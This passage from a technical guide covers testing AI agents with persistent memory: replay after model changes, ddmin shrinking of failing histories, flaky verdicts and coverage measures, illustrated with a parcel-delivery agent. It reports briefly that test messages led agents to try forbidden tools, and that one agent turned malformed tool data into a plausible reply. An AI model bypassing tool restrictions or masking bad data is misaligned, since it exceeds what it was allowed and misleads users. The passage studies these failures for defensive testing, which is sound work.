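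Another test on the same archived run showed a more practical difference, in whether a login token worked. Repeated logins had produced the same token every time with reseeding, but 20 different tokens under the declared settings. The run printed only the first token, so the output check didn't reveal this. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the current token and then tried to use the first one. The first token still worked under the declared settings. With reseeding, the environment rejected it because it was the token the code had just cancelled.

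The delivery agent could have a similar problem if its approximate search index uses random numbers when it adds a note. Two replays might produce identical notes and identical results for every test query, but the index could then link the next note differently in each, and later searches could retrieve different addresses. A tester who plans to continue from a replay should therefore include at least one new write and a later search in the check.

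### When an old log no longer applies

Replay becomes less informative as soon as the changed agent takes a different action. The original log contains no result for that action, and its later messages and tool results follow from the action the original agent took. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon the actions diverge after a change of model.

The experiment used coding agents on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents could run commands and edit files but had no long-term memory. Gonuguntla recorded runs with a small or a large model from the Qwen family, then branched from each run about 30% or 70% of the way through. Each branch reran the earlier commands in a fresh environment, and then either the original model or the other one continued live. The rerun commands gave the recorded return code in 99.99% of 11,702 cases, so faulty reconstruction is unlikely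 to explain the results.

| Change at the early point | Next action differed after the change of model | Next action differed with the same model | Later recorded actions still valid after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 73.9% | 35.2% | 3.2% |
| Large model to small | 76.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

The same-model controls are needed because some branches would differ even without the change. The small model varied much more than the large one, even at temperature 0. Subtracting the control rates leaves 38.7 and 71.1 percentage points attributable to the change. In the last column, a recorded action counts as valid only if it comes before the first difference. After an early change, at least 92% of the old log therefore described events that no longer occurred. Changes at the later point left 34% to 39% of the remaining actions valid.

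Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the result of switching models, basing each prediction on the new model's complete run on the same task. The predictions missed all three cases in which a switch led to success and included two successes that never happened. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of these five cases. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so the evidence about final outcomes is limited. The evidence about changed actions is much stronger, though it comes from one agent design and two compressed models.

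Small changes can leave old results useful. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a bound for outcomes scored from 0 to 1. Let ε be an upper limit on how much the old and new agents' probabilities can differ for any set of actions at a single decision, and let L be the number of decisions left. From the same state, their average scores differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ

With ε = 0.01 and 20 decisions left, the bound is 0.18. With ε = 0.7, it reaches 0.91 after two decisions, so we can infer almost nothing about the new agent from the old results. The bound requires ε to hold at every history that either agent could reach, which is hard to establish for a language model.

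A new memory-writing policy is an early change because it can affect the first note in the first session. If a developer changes the delivery agent to store "Moved from Leeds to York" instead of only "Address: York", recorded retrieval would still give the model notes that the changed agent would not have written. The tester therefore has to rebuild the memory by sending the customer's messages to the changed agent.

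The customer's recorded messages may remain usable for a while. In the parcel example, the customer would probably give an address, mention a diet and announce a move no matter what the agent replied. But if the new agent asks "Has your own address changed too?" after the remark about the sister, the log contains no answer.

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, provide more direct evidence about memory. They tested conversational assistants on 20 simulated users whose circumstances changed over time. In live tests, each assistant built its memory from its own conversations with the users, whereas in log-based tests it used conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Assistants with ten different memory designs, all using GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, then answered multiple-choice questions.

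Nine of the ten designs changed rank between the two tests. The best design in live conversations, which retrieved 30 memories at a time, fell to fourth in the log-based test. A version that retrieved only ten rose from third to first, so a developer who relied on the logs would have chosen it instead. The two designs' scores differed by only 0.016 in the live test and 0.020 in the log-based one, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect memory. Cheng and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

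To test a new memory-writing policy, a tester can replay the recorded messages up to the first reply that would plausibly change what the customer writes next. A simulated customer with the same facts can then continue the conversation. Simulators introduce their own errors, and *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends confirming any improvement found this way in a small live deployment.

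## Shrinking a failing history

A tester who can reproduce a failure still has to understand it. In a randomly generated failing history, most of the fifty or hundred messages may be irrelevant, and reading them seldom reveals which. A shrinking tool automatically tries removing parts of the history and leaves a part out if the same failure still occurs without it.

The standard algorithm is ddmin, which Hildebrandt and Zeller introduced in 2000 in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. They tried it on the Mozilla web browser, which had crashed after 95 user actions such as mouse movements and key presses. Only three of the actions mattered: pressing Alt and P to open the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it.

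### How ddmin works

The algorithm starts with a failing history and a number of parts, n, which is 2 at first.

1. Split the history into n parts of about equal size and test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part, set n back to 2 and start again.
2. If no part fails alone, leave out each part in turn and test the rest. If the rest still fails, keep it, lower n by one (but not below 2) and start again.
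3. If neither step finds a shorter failing history, double n, up to one part per event, and start again.
4. Stop when every part is a single event and no cut preserves the failure.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that it still fails but removing any single event makes the failure disappear. A shorter failing history may still exist, because removing two events together might preserve a failure that removing either one alone would not. Ruling this out can require testing every subset, and a history of 100 events has about 10³⁰ subsets.

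Zeller and Hildebrandt show in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* that ddmin needs at most m² + 3m tests for m events, or 10,300 tests for 100 events. In the worst case, it runs 4m tests while dividing the history into single events and finds nothing to cut. It then removes events one at a time, always trying the right one last, which takes another m² − m tests. In the best case, a single event causes the failure regardless of what surrounds it, and about 13 tests are enough for 100 events.

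### Eight events, 32 tests

Suppose the delivery agent treats "my sister still lives in Leeds" as a correction to the customer's own address, but only if the customer once lived in Leeds. The failure then needs events 1 (the Leeds address), 4 (the York address), 6 (the sister) and 8 (the parcel request). Suppose also that the failure happens every time.

| Current history | What ddmin tests | New tests | Result |
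|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Each half | 2 | Neither fails |
| 1–8 | Each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8), then the history without each pair | 8 | None fails |
| 1–8 | Each event alone | 8 | None fails |
| 1–8 | Without 1, without 2 | 2 | Fails without 2 |
| 1, 3–8 | Without 3 | 1 | Fails without 3 |
| 1, 4–8 | Without 1, without 4, without 5 | 3 | Fails without 5 |
| 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Without 1, 4, 6 and 7 in turn | 4 | Fails without 7 |
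| 1, 4, 6, 8 | Without each event in turn | 4 | None fails, so ddmin stops |

That makes 32 distinct tests, or 57 if the tool doesn't reuse earlier results. The worst-case limit for eight events is 88.

Removing one event at a time would take fewer tests here. One pass takes eight tests, and three more confirm that the result is 1-minimal. The early steps of ddmin remove nothing because every pair contains an event that the failure needs. Those steps save tests when only a few events in a long history matter, or when the important events are close together.

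The shortened history also lacks event 7, the end of the session, so the York message is still in the context window when the customer asks for the parcel. The bug is therefore worse than it first looked. A tester who wants a regression test for persistent memory should prevent the tool from removing event 7.

### Keeping a shortened history valid

Eighteen of the 32 histories aren't worth running. Thirteen contain no parcel request, so no parcel can go astray. The other five contain the new address without the earlier one, which breaks the precondition for giving a *new* address. If the tool rules out both groups in advance, the agent has to process only the remaining 14. ddmin treats an invalid history as "unresolved", which is neither a pass nor a failure, and tries a different cut.

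Preconditions alone don't track which steps use the results of earlier ones. The file-system test that Well-Typed describes tracks this with placeholders. The first call that opens a file returns Var 0, and a later write refers to Var 0 instead of a real file handle, which exists only once the test runs. After cutting steps from a history, the tool drops any write whose placeholder is no longer defined. Well-Typed also recommends making preconditions as liberal as possible, so that tests include operations that should produce an error. Following that advice, the tester would let a customer write "I've moved to York" without having given an address before, and 19 histories would have to be run.

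Customers' messages contain similar references, such as "the same place as last time" or "yes, the second one". A generator can store such a message as a template that points to event 4 and generate the wording after each cut. If a cut removes event 4, the generator must drop the message or point it to another address.

The reference model must also process each shortened history from the start. Without event 4, the customer's address is Leeds, so a parcel to Leeds is correct. A tool that still used York as the correct address would count it as a failure. It could then shrink the history to two events, a Leeds address and a parcel request, which the agent handles correctly.

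Some events can be removed only together. Suppose that between events 4 and 6 the customer moves back to Leeds and then to York again. Removing only the move to York makes Leeds the right destination, so the failure disappears. Removing only the move to Leeds has the customer move to York while already living there, which the tester's preconditions may forbid. Removing both preserves the failure, but ddmin tries this only if both moves happen to fall in the same part when it splits the history.

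Koopman, Achten and Plasmeijer, in *Model-Based Shrinking for State Based Testing*, use the reference model to find such groups. If the model returns to an earlier state, as it does when the address changes from York to Leeds and back, their tool tries to remove the whole cycle, then single events. They tested it on faulty programs for a simulated coffee machine. For one program, the failing sequences averaged 368 inputs and shrank to about six. Shrinking required sending the program 97,235 inputs on average when the tool removed only single inputs, and 951 when it removed cycles first.

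Koopman and colleagues warn that the real system may not return to its earlier state when the model does. For example, an agent's memory might still contain a note about the temporary return to Leeds. The tool can therefore use the model to choose which cuts to try, but it has to run each shortened history.

### When the verdict varies

In the worked example, a history either always failed or never did. If a shortened history still fails, but in only 30% of runs, testing it once will wrongly reject it 70% of the time. Testing it ten times and keeping it if any run fails reduces this to about 3%, but takes ten times as much computation.

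These errors add up over a whole reduction. With one run per history, there is a 24% chance that none of the four possible single cuts produces a failure, so ddmin removes none of the eight events. With ten runs per history, it has an 89% chance of detecting all four reductions the first time. If the tool stops testing a history at its first failure, the 14 valid histories take about 113 runs on average.

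Repeating runs also makes a tool more likely to accept a cut it should reject. If a cut lowers the failure rate to 0.05, the shorter history still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. A tool that accepts a cut after any failure could therefore reduce a history that fails often to one that rarely fails. It should instead compare the failure rates before and after the cut.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, developed a method for shortening a failing input when test results vary between runs. They tested it on an industrial program that assigns elevators to passengers with a randomized algorithm and on a simulated rover steered by a neural network, but not on memory agents. The basic version groups the failures of the original input, selects the most common group and runs each shorter input 30 times.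 One statistical test checks that the selected failure is still about as frequent, and another checks that its characteristics are similar.

Even 30 runs give limited precision. A significance test alone would detect a fall from nine failures to two (p = 0.04), but not from nine to three (p = 0.10). Valle and colleagues also set a limit on the odds ratio, which is stricter.

To save time, a second version of the method runs each candidate once and provisionally accepts it if the expected failure occurs. If not, it runs the candidate 30 times before rejecting it. It also verifies the final result with 30 runs and returns to an earlier candidate if the verification fails. This version had a lower median running time in all six elevator scenarios and all three rover circuits, though the difference was statistically significant in only three of the nine cases.

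The shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals in every case. For the rover, inputs shortened by the faster version reproduced it at a median rate of 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a shorter run allows less irrelevant random variation. The method probably also contributes, since it rejects inputs that fail much less often than the original.

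Their method removes only the beginning of an input and anything after the failure. The failure in the parcel example needs event 1, so the method would keep all eight events. It can also start the rover partway around the circuit, which is like restoring a snapshot. From a snapshot taken after event 5, events 6 and 8 would be enough to send the parcel to Leeds. That test is quick to run, but the snapshot still contains the effects of the first five events, and the tester doesn't know which of them matter.

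### Messages affect one another

Removing a message from a memory agent's history can change how the agent handles the rest. Without event 1, the agent may store the remark about the sister as a separate fact instead of merging it with the customer's address. Removing a message about diet may free a place among the top k notes, so the York note reaches the model and the failure disappears.

A 1-minimal history can therefore contain the diet message even though that message has nothing to do with addresses. The tester can check why it matters by replacing it instead of removing it. If the parcel still goes to Leeds when the customer mentions liking jazz instead of being vegetarian, the diet message probably mattered only because its note took up a place in memory.

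*TPBench* (2026), a benchmark for compressing dialogues, includes a similar control. Its experiments removed the turn in which a fact changed and every other turn containing the answer. For comparison, they removed unrelated turns by the same speakers, of similar length and position. On two sets of dialogues, removing the relevant turns changed 78 of 86 and 125 of 128 answers, while removing the control turns changed three and two. The model read the dialogues directly, without persistent memory, so no stored notes could displace one another. With a memory system, removing the control turns might have changed more answers.

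The same experiments show how repetition can hide a cause. On one set, strict accuracy was still 39% when only the turn with the update was missing, compared with 2% when all the turns with the answer were missing. If two messages can each cause a failure, neither is necessary, and ddmin will keep just one of them. Zeller saw this with the Mozilla page, which had several `<SELECT>` elements before it was shortened and one afterward. After fixing a bug, the tester should therefore rerun both the original history and the shortened one.

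*SkillReducer* (2026), which uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions that help an agent choose a skill, calls the test condition *monotone*. For histories, this is the further assumption that once a set of events causes a failure, adding more events from the original history can't prevent it. If that holds, a 1-minimal history has no shorter failing subset. Conversations often violate this assumption. For example, if a customer writes "just to confirm, I'm in York" after mentioning the sister, that message may prevent the failure, so the longer history passes where the shorter one fails. The result of ddmin can still be 1-minimal if verdicts are repeatable, but it may contain a shorter failing subset.

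### The same failure or another one

A shortened history may fail for a different reason than the original. Zeller found this when shrinking random inputs that crashed Unix programs. When he counted any crash as a failure, a 1,000-character input for the text formatter NROFF shrank to three characters, which triggered a different bug. Requiring the program to crash at the same place in the code, with the same chain of function calls, left 55 characters.

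Suppose the agent in the parcel example also uses any city it can find when it doesn't know the customer's address. The history could then shrink to events 6 and 8, in which the customer mentions a sister in Leeds and asks for a parcel. The parcel still goes to Leeds, but the agent never received an address in York, so it can't have overwritten one.

To tell the two bugs apart, the tool can record the point where the agent's memory first differs from the reference model, the notes the search returned, and the parcel's destination. It shouldn't compare everything. If the whole memory store had to match, the tool could never cut the vegetarian message, because its note would then be missing. Zeller makes the same point about crashes, where comparing all of the program's behaviour would make nearly all of the original input seem necessary.

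No published experiment appears to have tested shrinking on the histories of agents with persistent memory. The closest evidence comes from *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which shortened recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent. In each run, the agent tried to fix one issue in a software repository, using tools but no memory of earlier sessions.

A language model read each run and proposed a subset of steps to keep. A step is one message, such as a model response or a tool result. The test code repeated the commands and file edits from those steps in a fresh copy of the repository, and the agent then continued on its own. Wang and colleagues accepted a subset of a failed run only if the final code failed exactly the same tests as in the original run.

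The median failed run shrank from 129 steps to 8, and Wang and colleagues accepted a reduction for 78.9% of the 298 failed runs. In one example, a run of 103 steps had failed 14 tests. The first proposal kept 8 steps and the second kept 12, but they rejected both because each reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures. Another selection of 12 steps reproduced all 14. The first proposal would have passed if the only check had been whether the task failed.

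These results are encouraging for long agent runs, but they don't show that each of the eight steps caused the failure. The language model's proposals don't guarantee 1-minimality, and the agent made new decisions after the last repeated step. If a task is too hard for the agent, it may fail the same tests however it begins. Successful runs shrank even further, from a median of 127 steps to 4, which suggests that the agent's new decisions contributed much to the outcome.

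Repeating the steps is still far more reliable than reading the log. When Wang and colleagues made successful runs fail by inserting a single known fault, the language model identified the exact step in only 36.9% of cases.

*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that similarly preserves the original bug when it shortens a failing sequence, but for conventional software that keeps state between calls. In one bug, a compiler reuses the code it compiled for adding 6 and 3 when it should multiply them, and returns 9 instead of 18. The tool shortened 44 of 117 failing sequences, by 83% on average.

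The tool also repeats the failing call after clearing the compiler's state. If the result is then correct, the earlier calls caused the failure. A tester can do the same with the last event of a shortened history. Given an empty memory and a fresh context window, the delivery agent should ask where to send the parcel. If it still chooses Leeds, the city must be coming from something other than the earlier events, such as an example in its instructions.

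### Cutting messages, notes or text

A tester can shrink the conversation, the stored notes or the text that reaches the model. With each kind of cut, the tester reruns a different part of the agent's work and so learns something different about the failure.

| What the tool removes | What runs again | What the result explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation events | Storage, retrieval and the model's decision | Which messages the failure needs | Whether storage, retrieval or the decision went wrong |
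| Stored notes | Retrieval and the decision | Which notes in this memory lead to the wrong action | How the notes got there |
| Text in the context window | The decision | Which words mislead the model | Why the search returned them |

Removing stored notes is quicker than removing messages because the agent doesn't have to process the conversation again. But the tool must not remove the note that the right answer depends on. Suppose two Leeds notes keep the York note, which has the right address, out of the top k. If the tool removes the York note, the parcel still goes to Leeds, but the cause is now a missing address instead of a retrieval failure.

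In 150 cases, *StateWise* (2026) compared an agent's behaviour when one memory record was correct, corrupted or missing. Removing a corrupted record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed for the task, which a correct record would have supplied. A failure that persists after the removal may therefore have a new cause.

Removing a note also leaves behind anything the agent derived from it, such as a summary that still names Leeds. The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) therefore repeats the later steps that depended on the faulty memory. A shrinking tool would need to do the same, or it may produce a memory that no conversation could have created.

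*Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the third kind of cut. The tool gives every sentence in the model's input a unique label and instructs the model to cite the labels in its reasoning. It first drops the sentences the model didn't cite, then divides the rest as ddmin does. In the paper's example, a question-answering system wrongly states that a cloud function and its container image must belong to the same account. The tool traces the answer to one outdated sentence in the documentation.

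When the right answer is unknown, Zhu and colleagues run the same question at least ten times and treat the most common answer as correct. This would mislead a tester whose agent wrongly ships to Leeds in most runs. Their experiments cover only single prompts and documents. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) has a similar scope and applies delta debugging to the examples in a prompt. Neither paper covers how a sentence enters an agent's memory.

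For the parcel failure, it makes sense to shrink the conversation first, because only that reduction can reveal that the remark about the sister matters. The tester can then rerun the four remaining events, save the memory from a run that fails, and cut down its notes, keeping the York note if there is one. Shortening the model's input text is worthwhile only if the York note reaches the model and the parcel still goes to Leeds. Each run in that last step takes a single model call.

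## Measuring which sequences have been tested

Even if every generated history passes, the agent may still be faulty, because the histories may all resemble one another. To measure how varied they are, the tester can write a finite list of sequences the suite must exercise, such as "delete an address, then end the session". Each item is a coverage obligation, and coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test has met. The tester still needs the oracle to check whether the agent behaved correctly in those tests.

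### Pairs, triples and longer sequences

A tester might describe the delivery agent's histories with six operations: write a first address, update it, delete it, ask for a parcel, write an unrelated fact and end the session. These form 36 ordered pairs, counting repetitions such as two parcel requests in a row. If every order is possible, a sequence of 37 operations can contain all 36 pairs, because each operation after the first can complete a new pair. No pair has to occur twice, which can be shown by drawing each operation as a point and each pair as an arrow from its first operation to its second. A single walk can follow every arrow exactly once if the drawing is connected and each point has as many arrows leaving as arriving. This drawing is connected, and each point has six of each.

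In the same way, one sequence of 218 operations contains all 216 triples. Covering longer sequences soon becomes impractical. There are 60,466,176 sequences of ten operations, and a single test containing all of them would take about 19 years at ten seconds per operation.

Preconditions rule out some sequences. A customer can give a first address only if the agent should have none, and can update or delete an address only if there is one. This removes four pairs: write–write, update–write, delete–update and delete–delete. One valid sequence of 33 operations covers the other 32 pairs. If each test starts with an empty memory, 3,193,706 sequences of length ten remain. A tester may still want to try a few of the excluded pairs, since a real customer can ask the agent to forget an address it has already deleted.

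Counting operations alone doesn't record the state in which each one happens. For one address, the reference model has two states, "no address" and "address stored". These states give the following test obligations.

| Criterion | What the tests must exercise | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Every state | 2 |
| Transition coverage | Every possible operation in every state | 9 |
| Transition-pair coverage | Every two transitions that can follow each other | 41 |
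| Transition-triple coverage | Every three transitions that can follow one another | 188 |

A single test can cover all the transitions with nine operations, or all the transition pairs with 42. There are more transition pairs than operation pairs because some operations are possible in both states. For example, a parcel request followed by the end of a session counts as two transition pairs, one with an address stored and one without.

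Tests with full transition-pair coverage can still miss many memory failures. For example, when a parcel request follows an address update early in a history, the search may find the York note. After 50 more notes, others may have pushed it out of the top k. The reference model is in the state "address stored" both times, so one passing test early in the history covers the pair, even if the later case is never tested.

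The events behind a failure may also be far apart. In the shrinking example, the parcel went astray only if the customer gave the Leeds address, moved to York, mentioned the sister and then asked for a parcel, but other events could come in between. A tester can instead cover the relative order of events. Two tests, one running a list of different events in some order and the other in reverse, cover both orders of every pair. But four events have 24 relative orders, so covering all of them takes at least 24 tests, provided that preconditions permit every order.

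### The W-method's guarantee

For some systems, passing a finite set of tests proves that every longer sequence will work. Tsun Chow's W-method, published in 1978, constructs such a set. It needs a reference model with n states, an upper limit m on the number of states in the real system, and a set W of input sequences whose outputs distinguish any two states of the model.

1. Starting from a reset, bring the system to one of the model's states.
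2. Apply a sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs.
3. Apply a sequence from W to check which state the system has reached.

The tester repeats this for every state, every such input sequence and every member of W. If the system is deterministic, has at most m states and passes every test, it matches the model on input sequences of any length.

For example, a simplified delivery agent might have four inputs: a Leeds address, a York address, a remark about a sister in Leeds, and a parcel request. The reference model has three states (no address, Leeds and York). W needs only the parcel request, because the correct response to it differs in each state. If the tester assumes that the real agent also has at most three states, ten tests are enough, after dropping any test that is the start of a longer one. One of the ten gives the York address, then the remark about the sister, then the parcel request,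 and it catches an agent that always lets the remark overwrite the customer's address.

The agent in the shrinking example makes this mistake only if the customer once lived in Leeds. It therefore has two states for customers in York, and four states in total, but it passes all ten tests. If the tester sets m to 4, each test has two inputs in the middle instead of one. The suite grows to 40 tests, and one of them (the sequence Leeds, York, sister, parcel) fails.

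Each additional state multiplies the number of tests by four, because there are four inputs. With m = 10, the suite has 163,840 tests. In general, the suite's size grows in proportion to k^(m − n + 1) for k inputs, so the guarantee is practical only when the real system has at most a few more states than the model.

An agent with persistent memory breaks several of the method's premises.

| Premise | How the delivery agent breaks it | What a tester can do |
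|---|---|---|
| The same state and input always give the same result | The model stores the York address in some runs and misses it in others | Estimate failure rates by repeating tests |
| The number of states has a known limit | Any new note may change a later search | Test the store separately with a few fixed records |
| The inputs form a finite list | Customers can announce a move in any words | Choose some wordings and limit the claim to them |
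| The state changes only when an input arrives | Notes expire, and background jobs add new ones | Fix the clock and wait for the jobs |
| Each input has one correct output in a given state | The agent may ship the parcel or first confirm the address | Count all acceptable responses as one output |
| Every test can start from the same state | Memory survives the end of a session | Restore a complete snapshot |

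The tester can make the last three premises largely hold, but the unlimited number of states is harder to work around. If the agent forgets an address only after the customer has mentioned 20 other facts, it needs about 20 extra states to count them, which makes the test suite about a trillion times larger.

Randomness also undermines the conclusion. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 runs of each of the 40 tests, or 2,360 in all. Even if every run passes, the agent could still fail on longer histories. The W-method is still useful for the ordinary code that creates, updates and deletes records in the memory store, where a tester can control the inputs and keep the number of records small.

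### Tools, paths and declared workflows

According to Huo and colleagues, agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a suite is thorough enough. Developers rely on project-specific judgments, such as which runs to sample or how many failures to tolerate. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of behaviour, including memory states and the paths agents take, as well as coverage of code. Such a measure is most useful if, among suites of the same size, those with higher coverage find more faults. Size has to be held constant because larger suites usually cover more and find more faults anyway.

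In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj proposes five measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Tools the agent used, divided by tools available |
| Path coverage | Distinct sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many are possible |
| State coverage | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct abstract states seen and λ the number expected |
| Boundary coverage | Extreme parameter values tried, divided by all those listed |
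| Model coverage | Language models tested, divided by those the agent should support |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, so a suite that scores zero on any measure scores zero overall.

Path coverage has to be estimated because nobody can list all the paths an open-ended agent might take. One option is Chao1, a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If the tests reveal d distinct paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). With 40 paths, 20 seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimate is 60 and coverage is 67%. If the next test follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 63 and coverage falls to 65%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall this way, so a lower score alone isn't a reason to discard a test.

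The state coverage score depends on λ, a number that the tester chooses. Fifty abstract states score 63% if λ is 50, but 86% if λ is 25. The score also depends on which differences between states the abstraction keeps.

Bhardwaj argues that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures should find at least as many faults on average, and cites the paper's experiments as support. The experiments measure token use, cost and response times, but do not compare coverage with the number of faults found. Tests with deliberately inserted regressions were still in preparation. Like automata built from tool names, tool and path coverage leave out the parcel's destination.

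Other coverage lists come directly from an agent's code. In some systems, several agents hand work to one another, and developers declare which agent may use which tool. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) turns these declarations into four kinds of test obligation: reach each agent, have it use each of its permitted tools, follow each handoff and probe each restriction. An airline workflow with three agents and two tools has 13 obligations. Ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, or in its style, have 403 in total.

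For each tool link, handoff or restriction, a language model writes a customer message that should trigger the behaviour without naming the tool or agent. A program then runs the workflow and checks the log. The model has up to five attempts and sees the result of each. In one workflow, an assistant was supposed to hand Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent, but it answered the first three messages itself. It made the handoff only when the fourth message suggested connecting the customer with someone who could help in Spanish.

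The tests exercised 45 of the 65 permitted tool links and 31 of the 41 handoffs. (The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the counts in its tables add up to 403.) Many of the misses were links that required several handoffs. In an investment workflow, some of the listed tool links were handoffs that the test code couldn't call as tools, so no message could have covered them. A tester should remove such items from the list, just as preconditions remove impossible pairs of memory operations.

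For 23 of the 248 restrictions, Kahani and Bagherzadeh found that a message led an agent to try a forbidden tool. Each of these cases gives the developer a concrete problem to fix. The other 225 are harder to interpret, because either the restriction held or the messages were too weak to test it.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each main test set once, with simulated tools, and did not compare suites with different levels of coverage. They left for future work the question of whether their suites detect inserted faults. One of their robustness tests shows why a suite with full coverage still needs an oracle. When the test code made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply, and the test passed because the agent had called the right tool and the run hadn't crashed.

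### Retrieved notes and tool sequences

For document search, *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) defines chunk coverage as the share of stored passages that a test suite retrieves at least once. A tester can calculate it without knowing the right answers, then favour queries that reach passages no test has retrieved. The same measure, applied to the delivery agent's notes instead of passages, would show that no test has retrieved the York note.

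But the agent could also reach 100% coverage by retrieving each note for the wrong request. U-Fuzz found far more failures in A-Mem than coverage-guided search did at nearly equal coverage, which suggests that coverage alone can be misleading. The denominator also changes during a memory test, and each new note lowers coverage until a request retrieves it.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the sequences of tools that tasks require. TASTE, a program that generates benchmark tasks, starts with the tool calls, whereas benchmark authors usually write a scenario first and then work out which tool calls solve it.

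1. It samples sequences, choosing each tool according to the two before it. A language model judges whether each sequence is plausible, and TASTE adjusts its probabilities accordingly. In the airline domain, training raised the share of plausible sequences to 86.7%, compared with 6.7% for random selection.
2. It groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and picks one from the centre of each group.
3. A language model writes a customer request and database records for each sequence. An agent with partial hints then checks that the task is solvable.
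4. TASTE makes the task harder, for instance by making the customer vaguer or adding a misleading flight to the database.

The 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark contain 20 distinct pairs and 24 distinct triples of consecutive tools. TASTE's 50 tasks contain 133 pairs and 333 triples. With GPT-5.2 simulating the customer, Gemini-3-Flash solved 82% of the original tasks and 56% of TASTE's.

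This drop doesn't show that broader coverage exposes more faults, because the average number of tool calls in a solution also rose from 2.8 to 11.4. In a separate comparison of two agents on airline and retail tasks, the final hardening step alone reduced success rates by 36% to 55%.

Keren and colleagues controlled for length when they compared 100 TASTE sequences with 100 that GPT-6 Luna wrote directly. TASTE produced 68 distinct sequences and GPT-6 Luna 56, although GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools more evenly. They didn't turn these sequences into tasks, so no agent attempted them. The agents in the main experiments had no long-term memory. Because TASTE chooses each tool based on the previous two, it can't deliberately pair an address in the first session with a parcel request in the tenth.

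### What developers' own tests cover

Ordinary code coverage has somewhat better evidence behind it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests in ten open-source agent projects, including OpenClaw and Aider. They focused on code that depends on the language model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and carries it out. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. They detected 34% of the mutants created from it.

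Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. Ranking the ten projects by line coverage gives almost the same order as ranking them by mutants detected; only SWE-agent and Browser Use swap places. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. However, about 26% of the mutants went undetected even though the tests ran the changed code.

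Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code. The tests had tried every outcome for 43% of the decisions that inspect the contents of a tool call, but for only 22% of those that depend on the context an agent has accumulated. The researchers suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow an explicit format, while testing accumulated context requires recreating earlier events. Testing an agent's memory therefore involves some of the code that developers currently test least.

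Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for code that existing tests miss. It gives the model information about how the agent's components fit together. Within two hours per project, it raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by 26 percentage points on average. In another experiment, they gave it the locations of 250 past bugs, and its tests revealed 43. Without the information about components, it revealed 15, and general-purpose test generators revealed two.

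HarnessTester found 88 previously unknown bugs in recent versions of the projects, and developers had confirmed 69 of them. One affected the history that Browser Use saves to a file. Browser Use replaces passwords and other secrets before saving, but it missed any secret inside a nested list. A test could find this bug only by putting a secret in such a list and then inspecting the saved file.

These results are good evidence that agent projects need better tests, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. HarnessTester's tests also have more realistic setups, and in the experiment with past bugs, every tool was given information about where to look. Code coverage is most useful for the delivery agent's ordinary code, such as the function that marks an old address as outdated.

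### Memory obligations for the delivery agent

A list for memory should include the conditions that could make the agent lose or confuse an address. The list below is only an illustration, and no experiment has checked whether tests built from it find more faults than random histories do. Each test ends with a parcel request, and the tester varies four conditions.

| Condition at the parcel request | Values to cover |
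|---|---|
| Last change to the customer's address | First address; move to a new one; deletion; new address after a deletion |
| Sessions that have ended since that change | 0; 1; 3 |
| Notes added since that change | 0; k; 50 |
| Another person's city in memory | None; the customer's previous city; the customer's current city |

If the tester adds notes after the change, those notes should include any about another person's city. Of the 108 combinations, 18 are impossible, because a customer with only a first address has no previous city and a customer whose address the agent has deleted has no current one. Each of the remaining 90 obligations needs nine runs to catch a failure rate of 30%, for a total of 810 runs.

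To save runs, the tester could require only that every possible pair of values occurs in some test. This needs at least 12 tests instead of 90, but it could miss the parcel failure, which depends on three conditions: a move, a relative in the old city, and a remark about that relative after the move.

The tester should also decide what evidence shows that a test has met an obligation. Sending "I've moved to York" isn't enough, because the agent may store nothing. The tester can keep two counts, one for the operations the messages were meant to cause and one for the changes recorded in the store's log. If the York note is missing, the test has found a storage failure, but it hasn't tested whether the agent can retrieve York after 50 other notes. The tester can test that by restoring a memory that contains the York note.

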